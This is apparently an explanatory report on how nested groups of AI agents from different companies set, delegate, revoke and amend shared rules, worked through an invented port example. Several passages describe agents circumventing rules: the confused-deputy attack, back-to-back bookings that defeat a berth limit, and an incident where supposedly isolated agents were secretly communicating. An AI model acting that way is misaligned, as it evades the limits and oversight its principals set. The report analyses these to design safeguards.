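# Shared rules in nested groups of AI agents: who may set them, change them and impose them

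## Nested groups of AI agents and the rules they share

In a nested system of AI agents, groups of agents sit inside larger groups, and each level has its own rules. An agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal with some independence from moment-to-moment human direction. Most current agents consist of a large language model, which takes instructions in ordinary words, and software that runs the model in a loop: the model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before planning the next. Each agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. A company may run several teams of a few agents each, and those agents may also deal with the agents of suppliers and competitors under terms common to all of them. Towns, provinces and countries are nested in the same way, and much of the theory comes from the study of such human institutions.

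### An assistant that hands work to other companies' agents

Huawei's phones have an assistant, Celia, built into their operating system. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has adopted a single protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), for all dealings between Celia and the agents inside other companies' apps. An app's agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, finds the capability it needs and hands over the task without a human intermediary. Through A2A, Celia can pass a long-running job to an app's agent, operate the app's interface through that agent, or request recommendations from it. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect. Its users can start a message or a call through Celia, under what the foundation describes as dual authorization.

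Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a general pattern in which a coordinating agent breaks a request into subtasks and delegates them to specialist agents, often from different companies. If company X's agent hands a task to company Y's, which calls on company Z's, no human chose that combination, and company X may not know that Z's agent took part. Srinivasan is concerned with legal liability, but the same problem affects rules, because the requirements X sets for its own agent do not obviously bind Z's.

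The cross-company pattern exists but is new, and how common it is remains uncertain. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations, but this is the project's own account, and a company can back a standard without running many agents on it. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted firms in the middle of the year and found that deliberate coordination among agents was rare. Customer-facing systems that did chain agents together usually used a single hand-off, often with only one agent active at a time.

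A common message format also does not settle who has authority or which agents go first. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, put three specialist agents behind A2A and found that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking. In an example from TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, a salesperson updates one customer record. The update sets off work in finance, sales forecasting and possibly human resources, and somebody has to decide the order in which the agents act.

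### What single-agent safety leaves open

Much safety work tests agents, restricts what they can access and monitors what they do, one agent at a time. Reid and colleagues consider this work necessary and far from finished, but they argue that it is not enough to make a group safe. Some failures arise only between agents, so testing an agent alone will not find them. They cite one empirical study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination, such as an agent withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. Using one agent to check another also helps less than it might seem. They cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got an answer wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

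Those findings show that interaction matters, but they reveal little about rules between groups, because a single owner who discovers such a failure can rewrite the instructions of every agent involved. When the agents have different owners, no single owner can do this. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, considers agents from different vendors that share a building or a city's infrastructure. Ghoroghi argues that making each agent safe in isolation leaves open who answers for a harm that no single agent chose, and what rules should govern the whole population. The paper offers a research agenda and reports no trial of a working system, so its claim about this gap rests on argument.

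Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, finds a similar gap in bargaining. A person who authorises an agent to make deals is bound by those deals, but nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of them. Some of these are conventions, practices that agents follow because others do. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, while nobody has the authority to settle disputes between platforms. The Huawei and Tencent case suggests what this could look like.

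In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) list shared rules as one of four properties that make a population of agents a society, and they judge that no existing system has all four. The rules must set which actions agents may take, what information they can see, how conflicts are resolved and what happens after a violation. Agents that meet on the open internet without any such rules may interact constantly and still not form a collective.

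### Enclaves, federations and a port

An enclave is a group of agents within a larger group, with its own internal rules and its own authority to apply them. A federation is the larger group, made up of several enclaves and with shared rules that bind them all. A shared rule is one that binds agents in more than one enclave.

These terms fit two of the three tiers that Reid and colleagues distinguish. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can reach all of them. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a common environment on agreed terms, and each gives up the ability to correct the whole system alone. The third tier, the open environment, has no central authority. An enclave on its own belongs to the first tier, and joining a federation moves its dealings with other enclaves into the second. A company can make that move without noticing.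 Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers gains an outside agent as soon as one customer sends an agent instead.

Groups that are formally separate may not act independently. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) sets out the vocabulary that the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom and their colleagues developed for systems with many centres of authority. It quotes a caution from 1961 that whether formally independent centres actually function independently is an empirical question in each case. The caution also applies to AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the AI evaluation organisation METR into a July 2026 incident, found that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another.

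The running example is an invented port where three enclaves share the berths. Enclaves A and B belong to shipping carriers, and C belongs to a customs broker, whose agents book berth time when cargo needs inspection at the quayside. Each enclave has three teams of three agents, so there are nine agents in each enclave and 27 in the federation. Each company is the principal of its own nine agents and sets their internal rules, such as which of its ships goes first. One shared rule forbids any of the 27 agents to reserve a berth for more than 60 minutes at a time. This original rule is the baseline for measuring later departures. The figures are meant to keep the arithmetic easy, not to reflect real shipping.

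Suppose the three agents in one of A's teams book the same berth back to back, for 60 minutes each. Each agent keeps within the limit, so an inspector who examined any one of them would find nothing wrong, but the team holds the berth for three hours. All nine of A's agents could hold it for nine hours while B's ships wait outside. Whether A has broken the rule depends on what "at a time" means and who has the authority to decide that. Better testing of the agents will not answer either question.

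### Three levels of rules

The berth limit depends on other rules. Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared pastures, forests and irrigation water. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) distinguishes several levels at which people make rules, and lists "nested enterprises" among the features of long-lived institutions. Her *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005) calls these levels operational, collective-choice and constitutional-choice.

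- Operational rules govern day-to-day conduct. The 60-minute limit is one.
- Collective-choice rules settle who may make or change operational rules, and by what procedure. The port might have a rule that any new berth limit needs the consent of all three enclaves.
- Constitutional-choice rules settle who takes part in making the collective-choice rules, and how. A rule that gives the customs broker a seat when the port chooses its voting procedure would belong here.

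A rule's level depends on what it does, however important or trivial it may look. A change to a higher-level rule can also leave the wording of every rule below it unchanged. If the port amends its procedure so that only carriers need to consent, the berth limit stays at 60 minutes, but C can no longer stop A and B from raising it.

Writers on AI agents often treat Ostrom's two upper levels as one. Ghoroghi defines a constitution as a set of higher-order rules that bind every agent, whoever built it, and govern how lower rules arise, change and lapse. These higher-order rules must also be entrenched, meaning harder to amend than ordinary rules, and enforced by machinery separate from the agents. In this report, a constitutional rule is any rule about how to make, change or repeal other rules, which covers both upper levels. It has little to do with Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic's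 method for training a model to criticise and revise its own outputs against written principles. As Ghoroghi points out, that method shapes one model's dispositions during training, while a constitution for a group binds many different agents as they run.

### Ability, permission, obligation and power

Even when everyone agrees on a rule's level, it is ambiguous to say that an agent "can" change it. *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, by Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, formally describes systems whose members come from different makers and may pursue conflicting goals. One of their examples is a formal meeting. Anyone can physically bang a mallet on the table, but this closes the meeting only if its rules count that act, by that person, as closing it. They call this institutional power, the standing to change a rule or a status by a recognised act. A priest who performs a marriage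 exercises the same kind of power.

In the port the four notions look like this:

| Notion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ability | The agent's software and access let it perform the act | An agent of carrier B can send the berth system a request for 90 minutes |
| Permission | The rules allow the act | The same agent may reserve a berth for 45 minutes |
| Obligation | The rules require the act | An agent must release its berth if the ship leaves early |
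| Institutional power | The act, by this agent, changes a rule or a status | The agent serving as registrar confirms a request, and the berth becomes reserved |

Artikis and colleagues argue that power and permission have no fixed relationship, and that it is sometimes worth forbidding an agent to do what it has the power to do. For example, the registrar might have the power to publish a new berth limit once the enclaves have agreed on one, but be required to notify all three first. If it publishes without notice, the new limit takes effect, but the registrar has broken a rule. By contrast, an agent of A with write access to the file where the port stores the limit might change 60 to 90. It is able to edit the file but has no power to change the limit, which is still 60 minutes even if every machine in the port now reads 90. Software developers can easily miss this second case, because a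 program that consults the file has no other source for the rule.

Under the same distinctions, the port can deal with a forbidden 90-minute booking in three ways. It can block the message, which removes the agent's ability to send it. It can let the message through but treat it as void, so the agent can send the request but lacks the power to reserve anything. Or it can let the booking stand and penalise the agent afterwards, in which case the agent had the ability and the power but not the permission. Artikis and colleagues describe all three responses for auctions, where one penalty for bidding out of turn is losing the power to enter other auctions.

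Their framework rests on three stated simplifying assumptions: there is a single society, it contains a single institution, and the rules stay fixed while the system runs. None of these assumptions holds at the port. A's agents are subject to both A's rules and the federation's, and the federation may amend the berth limit on any working day. An agent can therefore hold power in one group and none in another. The agent that orders A's queue of ships can change the order with one message, but the same message about B's queue has no effect.

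### Four questions about one rule

Several parties might have the authority to change the 60-minute rule, including the three companies acting together, a port authority above them, and the agents themselves by some kind of vote. Much depends on delegation, in which one holder of authority grants some or all of it to another. Permission to book berths for A does not give an agent any authority over the terms of booking.

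The size of the change also matters. Raising the limit from 60 minutes to 65 would trouble almost nobody, and neither would adding another five minutes, but twelve such steps would double it. The twelfth step looks small when measured from the previous limit, but it leaves the limit 60 minutes above the baseline.

Even if the text of a rule never changes, somebody has to settle disputes about what it means. A can say that its back-to-back bookings obey the rule as written, and B can say that they defeat its purpose. If each enclave applies its own reading, the port has two different berth limits. If one of the three decides for everybody, it has a stake in the outcome whenever its own ships or cargo are waiting.

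It is also unclear whom the rule may bind. A, B and C accepted it, or at least their principals did. Suppose a carrier D arrives with nine agents of its own. It never agreed to the rule, and it has no other port within reach. The federation can tell D to accept the limit or stay at sea, and D will probably accept. It is harder to tell whether acceptance on those terms gives the federation any right to hold D to the rule than whether the federation has the power to do so.

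## Where authority over rules comes from and how far it reaches

The agents at the port book berths under authority delegated to them. Designs for AI agents usually require that the recipient's authority be a subset of the grantor's, and that everyone who received authority through a grantor lose it when the grantor does.

### One chain at the port

Suppose the federation lets carrier A book any of four berths for up to 60 minutes at a time. Carrier A passes part of this authority to one of its teams, which may book berths 1 and 2. The team's lead agent then authorises another agent to book berth 2 for up to 45 minutes, today only. Each grant stays within the limits of the one above it. If the lead agent tried to authorise a booking at berth 3, or one of 90 minutes, the grant would be void because the lead agent does not have that authority itself.

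A program can check this only if each grant describes its scope precisely enough for the program to decide whether an action falls within it, without a person interpreting the words. *Authority Graph Formalisation* (Sempf, 2026) divides scope into the kind of decision, the things it covers, the circumstances in which it applies and the limit on its extent. Each grant also carries a record of who made it, traceable to the original source.

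A can delegate rule-making power in the same way. If A lets the team set its own booking limit, the team may choose 30 or 50 minutes but not 70, because A could not have chosen 70 either. The power granted is a subset of the grantor's own when the grantor could have made every rule the recipient can make.

The subset test doesn't catch agents that together take too much of a limited quantity. When A's nine agents hold one berth by booking it back to back, each agent's grant can still be a valid subset of A's authority. Preventing this requires someone to keep a running total. *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft protocol posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), does this for computing budgets. When one agent's session gives budget to another, a coordinator replaces both credentials, reducing the donor's allowance and increasing the recipient's.

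The subset principle also cannot explain where a chain of grants begins. Every grant needs a grantor with at least as much authority, so the chain must start with someone whose authority nobody in the system granted. Sato's draft and *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) both take this starting point as given. In Sato's draft it is a person with a registered key, and in *VERA* it is a "trust anchor" that everyone recognises in advance.

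Authority at the port comes from more than one source. A's agents get their right to book berths from the federation, but their authority to decide which of A's ships goes first comes from A's owners. The federation never had that authority, so it cannot delegate it or take it back.

### Credentials that can only narrow

The subset principle is much older than language-model agents. In capability-based security, a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it. The program can give another program that reference or a weaker version, such as a read-only one, but it cannot make a stronger one. *Cross-Domain Governance*, an essay in Sempf's series on agent systems, credits Miller with the general principle that authority in this form can only shrink as programs pass it along.

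Google's Macaroons apply the same idea to credentials. A holder can add a condition, such as "berth 2 only", before passing the credential on. Each condition produces a new signature, calculated from the previous one, and the holder passes on only the new signature. The recipient cannot calculate the old signature from the new one, so it cannot remove the condition. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a current agent system, CAPMAS, that uses Macaroons to carry limits on delegated authority.

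Sempf also traces the principle to Bell and LaPadula's 1975 model for classified information, under which nobody may read above their clearance or write to a lower level. That precedent fits less closely, because the model restricts where information may travel, while delegation concerns who may give authority to whom.

Giving an agent narrow credentials does not stop it from using them for the wrong party. In what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, an agent that lacks permission for an action asks one that has it to perform the action, and the second agent complies. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially susceptible because developers generally do not train models to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it.

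Narrowing prevents only part of this attack, although Sato claims that it prevents the attack structurally. An agent of A cannot cancel B's booking itself if its credential does not cover cancellations, but it can ask the port's registrar, whose credential does cover them. If the registrar does so, the booking is cancelled without any grant having widened. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking at every privileged action that the principal authorized the request.

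### Taking authority back

Under Sato's draft, a registry records which credential each new credential came from, and these records form a tree. The registry refuses to issue any credential that would exceed its parent. It can also revoke a credential and everything below it in one step. If the federation withdraws A's booking authority this way, the agent with 45 minutes at berth 2 loses those minutes too, even if nobody at the federation knew that the agent existed.

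The agents still have to stop working. Sato recommends that the revocation reach every session within 30 seconds when all sessions run in one network region. If a session does not acknowledge the revocation, the system treats it as unresponsive and revokes it for that reason. An agent may already have done something irreversible, such as ordering a crew to cast off, so the system must also classify the state of the work as clean, partial or unknown. Partial work requires human review, and the system must treat unknown work as partial.

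*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) separates the same two problems. Older research established which authority survives a policy change, but a system with long-running agents must also deal with operations it admitted before the change.

Sato lists eight grounds for revocation and specifies who may restart the work after each. The human principal has to authorise a restart after several of them, including an action outside an agent's scope, a deadlock and a suspected compromise. After a scheduled rotation, the operator may authorise the restart and then notify the principal.

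The draft has no standing as a standard. The IETF lists version 05, dated 7 September 2026, as an individual submission, which anyone can post without the organisation's endorsement. It expires on 7 March 2027 unless Sato replaces it. The draft is also inconsistent about how much authority a grantor can pass on. Its definition requires the recipient to have strictly less authority than the grantor, but its formal rule requires only a subset, which could be equal. Under the strict version, a coordinating agent could never hand its whole job to a replacement.

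Authority can also be made to expire without a stop message. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that remain valid only while the parent agent regularly proves that it is still active. If the parent disappears, its descendants lose their authority after a limited time. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, giving each agent a fixed lifespan in case a shutdown signal fails to reach all of them.

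A tree works when each agent has one grantor. Suppose instead that A and B share a berth calendar and each independently authorises one of C's agents to read it. If A withdraws its grant, a cascade down A's branch cuts the agent off, although B still authorises it. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation. In their model an agent should lose authority only if every path from a trust anchor to that agent ran through the withdrawn grant. If G is the network of grants and e is the grant withdrawn, the agents that should lose authority are

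reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

which means everyone reachable before the withdrawal, minus everyone still reachable after it.

When A and B withdraw their grants together, the system must calculate the effect of both withdrawals at once. Neither withdrawal alone cuts off C's agent, because the other grant would still be in place, so a program that calculated the two effects separately and added them up would revoke nothing.

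Liu and colleagues replayed 500 recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents. The runs covered 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 of which included at least one agent with several grantors. A tree cascade wrongly revoked shared agents in all 320 cases where another valid grant remained, while their method left those agents in place. The replays show that the error occurs in working software, but they are weaker evidence of how often companies would encounter it.

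The result also assumes that one valid grant is enough. If the calendar required permission from both A and B, A's withdrawal alone should cut off C's agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies need a different calculation. Before anyone can revoke authority correctly, the parties have to settle whether permission from any one grantor is enough or all of them must give it.

### When the next enclave cannot verify the grantor

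Suppose A's agent asks C's inspection agent to arrange a quayside inspection and grants it the authority to book berth 2 for 45 minutes. C's software has no record of A's agent. It can read the grant, but it cannot determine whether A's agent or the team above it had that authority, or whether A has since revoked the grant.

C can refuse, and then the inspection does not happen. It can also take A's word for it, but then only A's honesty and competence enforce the subset principle. If C's agent delegates again, the next agent inherits the same uncertainty. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result showing that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent downstream.

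Revocation fails at the same boundary. If A's registry covers only A's agents, cancelling the branch stops those agents, but C's agent keeps its authority to make bookings even though the source of that authority is gone. Liu and colleagues call this under-revocation. It is the more dangerous error because an agent that should have stopped keeps acting.

The proposed remedy is for companies to exchange public keys in advance and sign every grant and revocation. C can then check the whole path without consulting a central office. But C can check only the records that have reached it, so a revocation still in transit has no effect. The method also does not address companies that sign conflicting records for different recipients.

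Signatures also don't settle what a grant means. Reid and colleagues note that two organisations can use the same message format but interpret a field labelled "authorised" differently. To A it might mean that a person approved this particular booking, and to C that the booking falls within a standing budget. Once A's agent has made a binding commitment to C, A cannot undo it alone, whatever happens to the agent's credentials.

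### Rules that govern other rules

Delegation controls what agents may do, but a federation may also want to control the internal rules that its enclaves impose on those agents. King's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Governing Governance* (2016), models this with "multi-tier institutions". First-tier norms are obligations and prohibitions that apply to agents. Second-tier norms apply to first-tier norms, and there can be further tiers above these.

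In King's notation, obl(a, d) means that a must happen before d, and pro(a, d) means that a must not happen before d. One norm can govern another because a can itself be an obligation or a prohibition.

At the port, suppose A has an internal rule that ten minutes before a booking ends, the agent must book the same berth again:

obl(rebook, booking ends)

The federation might forbid this kind of rule whenever another company's ship is waiting:

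pro(obl(rebook, booking ends), queue clears)

Suppose B's ship joins the queue at minute 30 of A's booking. At minute 50, A's rule requires its agent to rebook. A program comparing the two tiers reports a violation at that moment, before the agent has rebooked. Even if the agent disobeyed A and released the berth, A would still have breached the federation's norm by imposing the obligation.

King's example is a phone app that collects sound recordings and whose rules are subject to government rules. He ran a program on three events and found three breaches. The app fined a user called Ada for entering a street, because a drafting error made any change of location a violation. It also forbade her to turn off her microphone in a private place. And it required a child, Bertrand, to share his location, which the government rules prohibited until he turned 14.

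The thesis also includes a method for repairing rules, which looks for the smallest change that removes the breach. A could comply by deleting its rebooking rule, but it would be a smaller change to keep the rule and add an exception for when another company's ship is waiting.

This kind of check tests the rules only against a given sequence of events, so it will miss a rule that goes wrong only in other circumstances. Whoever runs it also needs the text of the lower rules, which A may not want to disclose. Higher rules also tend to be more abstract than lower ones. For example, a charter may protect private life, while a statute requires companies to store communications data. King handles this difference in a fuller version of his framework, which he applies to European data-retention law, but the version that repairs rules assumes that both tiers use the same concepts.

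King and Sempf differ on what happens to a rule once the check finds it in breach. King treats the higher norms as limits on what rule-makers should do, so in terms of the earlier distinction, A lacks permission to make its rule. A court might enforce those limits with a fine or by annulling the rule, but the rule would bind A's agents until somebody changed it. In Sempf's design, a lower rule that contradicts a higher one is invalid from the start. A lacks the power to make it, so the agents never had to rebook.

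### One practitioner's three-tier federation

In *Cross-Domain Governance*, Sempf proposes a system for organisations that do not share a single authority. A global constitution contains a few invariants, conditions that no member's agents may violate. Each organisation keeps its own constitution for its internal affairs. A contract between two organisations can specify how their rules combine, what conditions must hold at the boundary and where deadlocks are escalated. By default, both sides must approve an action.

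The system checks the pairwise contract first, because it is the most specific, and then the organisation's constitution if the contract doesn't cover the case. It always checks the global invariants last, and no lower-level rule can override them. Under the subset principle, applied here between organisations, a contract can add conditions to what an organisation already permits its agents to do, but it cannot give them new authority.

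Sempf argues that the design saves work. Ten agents could need 45 contracts, one for every pair, whereas three organisations need a global constitution, three constitutions of their own and a few pairwise contracts. At the port, 243 pairs of agents span two enclaves, but three pairwise contracts would cover them all. Most of the saving comes from making contracts between companies instead of between agents, and companies would probably do that anyway. A federation of 20 enclaves could still need 190 contracts, though it would need fewer if most pairs had no conflict to settle.

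The global tier deliberately contains few rules. Sempf's implementation has two invariants: no irreversible action without an audit trail, and no expansion of scope while the system's state is unconfirmed. Both set conditions for acting but leave agents to choose the action. The port's 60-minute limit would not fit this tier because it restricts the action itself. It would have to go into the pairwise contracts, so A and B could agree on 90 minutes while each kept to 60 with C.

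Sempf acknowledges a more serious gap. Each organisation uses its own software to enforce the global invariants on itself. If A loads a weaker version, it breaches the global constitution, but B and C cannot detect this under the design. They can read A's record of approving an action and the reason A gave, but they cannot check whether A applied its rules correctly. Sempf leaves verification to a separate protocol, which the essay does not supply.

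### The same dispute under three structures

Reid and colleagues assign a system to one of their three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, trust rests on knowing where the agents came from; in a federation, on the shared framework; and in an open environment, on verifying each interaction. The tier depends on how an organisation chooses to deploy its agents, not on how advanced the technology is. An "organisation" can also be a division or a team, so one large company may contain a federation.

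Their main conclusion is that more of the available controls lie beyond the deploying organisation's reach at each successive tier. However, they exclude cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, a possibility that Sempf's design also leaves open.

To compare the structures, suppose that A's agents have rebooked one berth for three hours and B wants them to stop.

If all three companies answer to a port authority, B complains to it and it narrows or revokes A's booking authority. The strongest argument for a single hierarchy is that someone can stop harm at once, even when it comes from agents the authority didn't know existed. This matters a great deal when agents act faster than people can negotiate. But a mistake by the port authority also affects all 27 agents at once, and independent companies may refuse to accept a shared authority. Sempf considers a single authority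 structurally impossible for organisations with different obligations and risk tolerances.

In a federation by agreement, B relies on terms that A accepted. The companies might run the shared framework themselves or leave it to a platform that sets the terms of entry. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within a common framework. The best argument for this structure is that B gets a claim against A without either company giving up control of its internal affairs. A's consent may also help to justify holding it to the rules. But enforcement can be slow, because if A disputes the claim, B depends on cooperation, contract procedures or courts while its ship waits. A shared booking system that refused the fourth consecutive hour would help,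 but the companies would have to trust whoever runs it.

The port could also have several authorities, none of which ranks above the others. A berth operator controls the quay, a harbour master controls ship movements and a customs office controls inspections. The operator might tell A to leave while customs orders its cargo to stay. One way to handle such conflicts is to give each authority precedence on its own subject. Sempf distinguishes this from hierarchy because no authority is superior in general. The customs order would prevail during the inspection, and the operator's order would prevail afterwards.

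The strongest argument for overlapping authorities is that a single failure or takeover does not compromise the whole system. In *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for future institutions in which an agent's identity, mandates and record of past rulings travel with it between platforms, so that different sources of authority can coexist. They are concerned that uncertainty about liability will otherwise favour large companies, which can best afford the risk.

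Overlapping authority is hardest to manage when subjects do not divide cleanly. *Nesting of Communities*, a short outline for distributed computing systems, proposes that outer rules apply wherever an inner group has none, and that new obligations must not conflict with those outer rules. This works for one group inside another, but it doesn't resolve cases where two outer groups impose incompatible rules on the same agent. If the agent needs permission from only one authority, it can go to the most lenient, but if it needs permission from all of them, any one can block it.

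## How shared rules are adopted and amended

Suppose carriers A and B want to raise the port's berth limit from 60 minutes to 90, and the customs broker C objects. Rules are fixed in the framework of Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, so it cannot represent this change. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) gives agents a procedure for amending their rules as they work. This formal design long predates language-model agents. Artikis checked its logic with reasoning software but did not try it on a deployed system.

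### Rules that agents can change while they work

The design arranges rules in levels. Level 0 contains the everyday activity, called the object protocol. In Artikis's example, several agents share one resource, a chair assigns it to one of them at a time, and a server carries out the current holder's requests. A port could assign a single berth this way, with its registrar as chair.

Some level 0 rules are permanent. The others are "degrees of freedom", and each has a list of possible values. The example has three:

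- how the chair picks the next holder (four options, including first come, first served)
- how many times in a row the chair may choose the same agent (3, 6 or 9)
- whether the holder may use the resource for anything or only for the purpose it declared

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible sets of rules. The agents choose among them but cannot write a rule that the designers left out, so the port could move to 90 minutes only if 90 was already on the list. The wording of the options also matters, because the second rule counts turns by one agent, so A's agents could still hold a berth by taking turns.

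Level 1 is a vote on the rules of level 0. The only part of level 1 that can change is the majority needed, such as a simple majority or two-thirds. Level 2 is a vote on what that majority should be, and none of level 2's rules can change. A designer can add levels, but the rules of the top one always stay fixed. These are levels of rules, not of groups, and the same agents may take part in all of them.

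Before any vote, the agents go through what Artikis calls a transition protocol. The whole sequence runs as follows:

| Step | Who has the power | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Any agent that shares the resource, but not the chair | Puts forward a different set of rules, if it passes a consistency check and no vote is already running at the level above |
| Second | Any other sharing agent | Keeps the proposal alive; without a seconder it lapses |
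| Object | Any sharing agent | Forces a debate and a vote; without an objection the change takes effect at once |
| Argue | The proposer and the objector | Debate the change before the vote |
| Vote | Sharing agents with no sanction against them | Decides whether the motion has enough support |
| Declare | The chair | Changes the rule, if the chair declares the motion carried |

The consistency check removes three of the 24 rule sets, and no agent has the power to propose them. Under those three, the chair would give priority to agents that declared a particular use, but the winner could then use the resource for something else. An agent may also have the power to make a proposal but be forbidden to make it, for example because the new rules would be too far from the current ones.

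Adoption without a vote saves time, but it could let two agents out of 27 change the port's limit. One of A's agents proposes 90 minutes, another seconds it, and the change stands if nobody from B or C objects. Artikis requires the proposer and seconder to be different agents, but they can serve the same company. He also leaves deadlines out of the formal rules for simplicity, so whoever builds the system must decide how long the others have to object. Requiring a seconder from another company would be a simple safeguard.

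The chair and the record of sanctions also need monitoring, because both can affect whether a rule changes. If 20 agents vote to raise a limit from 60 minutes to 90 but the chair never declares the result, the limit stays at 60. An agent with a sanction on record cannot vote, so whoever imposes sanctions can influence who can vote. Artikis allows the record to be temporary or permanent.

The reasoning software confirmed that no agent is ever both obliged and forbidden to propose a change, and that a valid declaration always changes the rule. These results cover only the design's internal logic. Experiments would be needed to find out how real agents would use the power to propose and vote.

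A rule-making system could instead rely on ordinary language. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider imagines each online community writing a constitution for an AI agent to carry out, including the vote needed to revise it. A platform hosting many communities could add a "meta-constitution" that limits what their constitutions may contain. Members could then adopt rules in their own words, without a programmer. But a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, which makes it less reliable for counting votes. Schneider, who long favoured strict software for this job and says he changed his mind reluctantly, suggests adding predictable checks, such as letting a supermajority overrule the agent. The paper is a reflection and reports no trial.

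### The price of agreement

Neither design specifies how large a majority the port should require. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat this choice as a trade-off between external costs and decision-making costs. External costs are what a member expects to suffer from other people's actions, including decisions the group takes against the member's wishes. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of taking part and reaching agreement.

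Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* relates both costs to the number of members who must agree. Let N be the size of the group and n the number whose agreement a decision needs. For member i, the external cost Cᵢ(n) falls as n rises and reaches zero when n = N, because a member with a veto can stop anything harmful. The decision-making cost Dᵢ(n) rises with n. A rational member prefers the n that makes

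Cᵢ(n) + Dᵢ(n)

as small as possible.

Buchanan and Tullock expect the time and effort needed to reach a decision to rise steeply as the required share of members nears unanimity. When a decision needs only some of the members, its supporters can replace anyone who demands too much with another member. Under unanimity, the decision needs everyone's consent, so each member can hold out for most of the gain.

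Suppose C expects to lose 40 hours a year to harmful changes and none to negotiation if any one enclave can change the berth limit alone. If two must agree, it expects to lose 15 hours to harmful changes and 5 to negotiation. If all three must agree, it expects to lose none to harmful changes and 30 to negotiation. The totals are 40, 20 and 30 hours, so C should prefer to require agreement by two of the three.

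Now suppose the decision is whether carriers may push customs inspections off the quay altogether, and the expected losses are ten times larger. The totals become 400, 155 and 30, so C should insist on unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock likewise conclude that different kinds of decisions should have different voting rules. A member will want something close to a veto over decisions that could take away established rights, but may accept an easier rule for routine business.

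*The Costs of Decision-Making* observes that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only decision-making costs are counted. A could set the limit without negotiating, and B and C would bear the consequences.

The model does not fit the port exactly. It assumes that members cannot tell in advance who will be in the deciding group, but C can make a good guess, since A and B are both carriers. C therefore expects to lose more under a two-of-three rule than A does, and they may never agree on the best voting rule. Unanimity also protects members only from new decisions, so if the 60-minute limit already harms C, A can keep it in place by refusing every change.

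AI agents might make agreement easier to reach, because they can exchange hundreds of offers while people are still arranging a meeting. That speed should reduce the time and effort needed to find terms that everyone likes. It does less to prevent holding out for better terms, which can benefit a fast negotiator as much as a slow one.

### How eight agents can outvote nineteen

Nested groups complicate the count. Suppose the port decides by majority at every level. Two of the three agents in a team decide the team's vote, two of the three teams decide the enclave's vote, and two of the three enclaves decide for the federation. A motion can then pass with

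2 × 2 × 2 = 8 agents

out of 27, or 30%, against the wishes of the other 19. A fourth level of the same kind would lower this to 16 of 81, or 20%. With large groups in place of threes, each level needs only just over half, so three levels could let slightly more than an eighth of the agents decide.

The eight win only if they are spread as two agents in each of two teams, in each of two enclaves. Of the 2,220,075 ways to choose eight agents from 27, only 2,187 win, about one in a thousand, so eight supporters chosen at random will almost certainly lose. The danger comes from someone who knows which agents to persuade, or who can assign agents to teams.

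Raising the threshold at each level does not necessarily help. Two-thirds of three is two, so under a two-thirds rule eight of the 27 agents can still carry a motion. A three-quarters rule requires all three votes at every level, which lets any one agent block everything. If all three enclaves must agree but simple majorities suffice below them, 12 agents (2 × 2 × 3), or 44%, can carry a motion that the other 15 oppose.

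A better remedy is to count agents directly, either across the whole port or within each enclave. In the table, each enclave's vote follows the majority of its nine agents, except in the first row:

| Rule for changing 60 minutes to 90 | Fewest agents who can pass it | Fewest who can block it | Can A and B overrule C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities of teams, then enclaves | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Simple majority of all agents | 14 | 14 | Yes |
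| Two-thirds of all agents | 18 | 10 | Yes, if all 18 of theirs agree |
| All three enclaves | 15 | 5 | No |
| Double majority: most agents and two enclaves | 14 | 10 | Yes |

These counts assume that agents vote separately. If each company tells its agents how to vote, its share of the vote depends mostly on how many agents it chooses to run. Under a simple majority, A could double its agents to 18 and hold half of the port's 36 votes. It would then need one more agent from B or C. Starting nine more agents may be much easier than persuading five existing ones.

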